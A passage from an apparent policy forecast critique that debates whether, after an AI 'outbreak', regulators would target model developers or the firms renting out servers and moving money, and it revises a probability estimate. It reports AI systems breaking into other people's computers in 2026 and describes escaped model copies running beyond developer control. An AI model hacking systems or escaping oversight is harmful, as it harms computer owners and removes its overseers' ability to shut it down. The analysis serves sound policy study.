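Politicians' conduct in 2026 casts doubt on the forecast's assumption that they would respond to an outbreak by requiring companies to identify their customers. AI systems from four companies broke into other people's computers that year, one of them in a campaign that lasted days, and almost everyone in Washington who reacted wanted to know what the developers had done wrong. The FRONTIER Act deals with audits and incident reports. After an outbreak, voters might be much angrier with the company that built the AI than with companies that rent out servers, and there are only a handful of such developers to regulate. If politicians did focus on developers, the forecast's probabilities are all too high, and civil-liberties groups would spend the year after an outbreak arguing about who may publish a model.

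This argument is strong in the nuisance case, and if it is right, the 40 percent for large rentals should be nearer 20. It is weaker if many people have died. In 2026 the developers were an obvious target because the models were running on their computers, and stopping the tests stopped the attacks. In an outbreak the developer would have lost control, and punishing it would not shut down any copies of the model. Officials would still need to find the machines and the money, and the companies they could give orders to would be those that rent out machines and move money.
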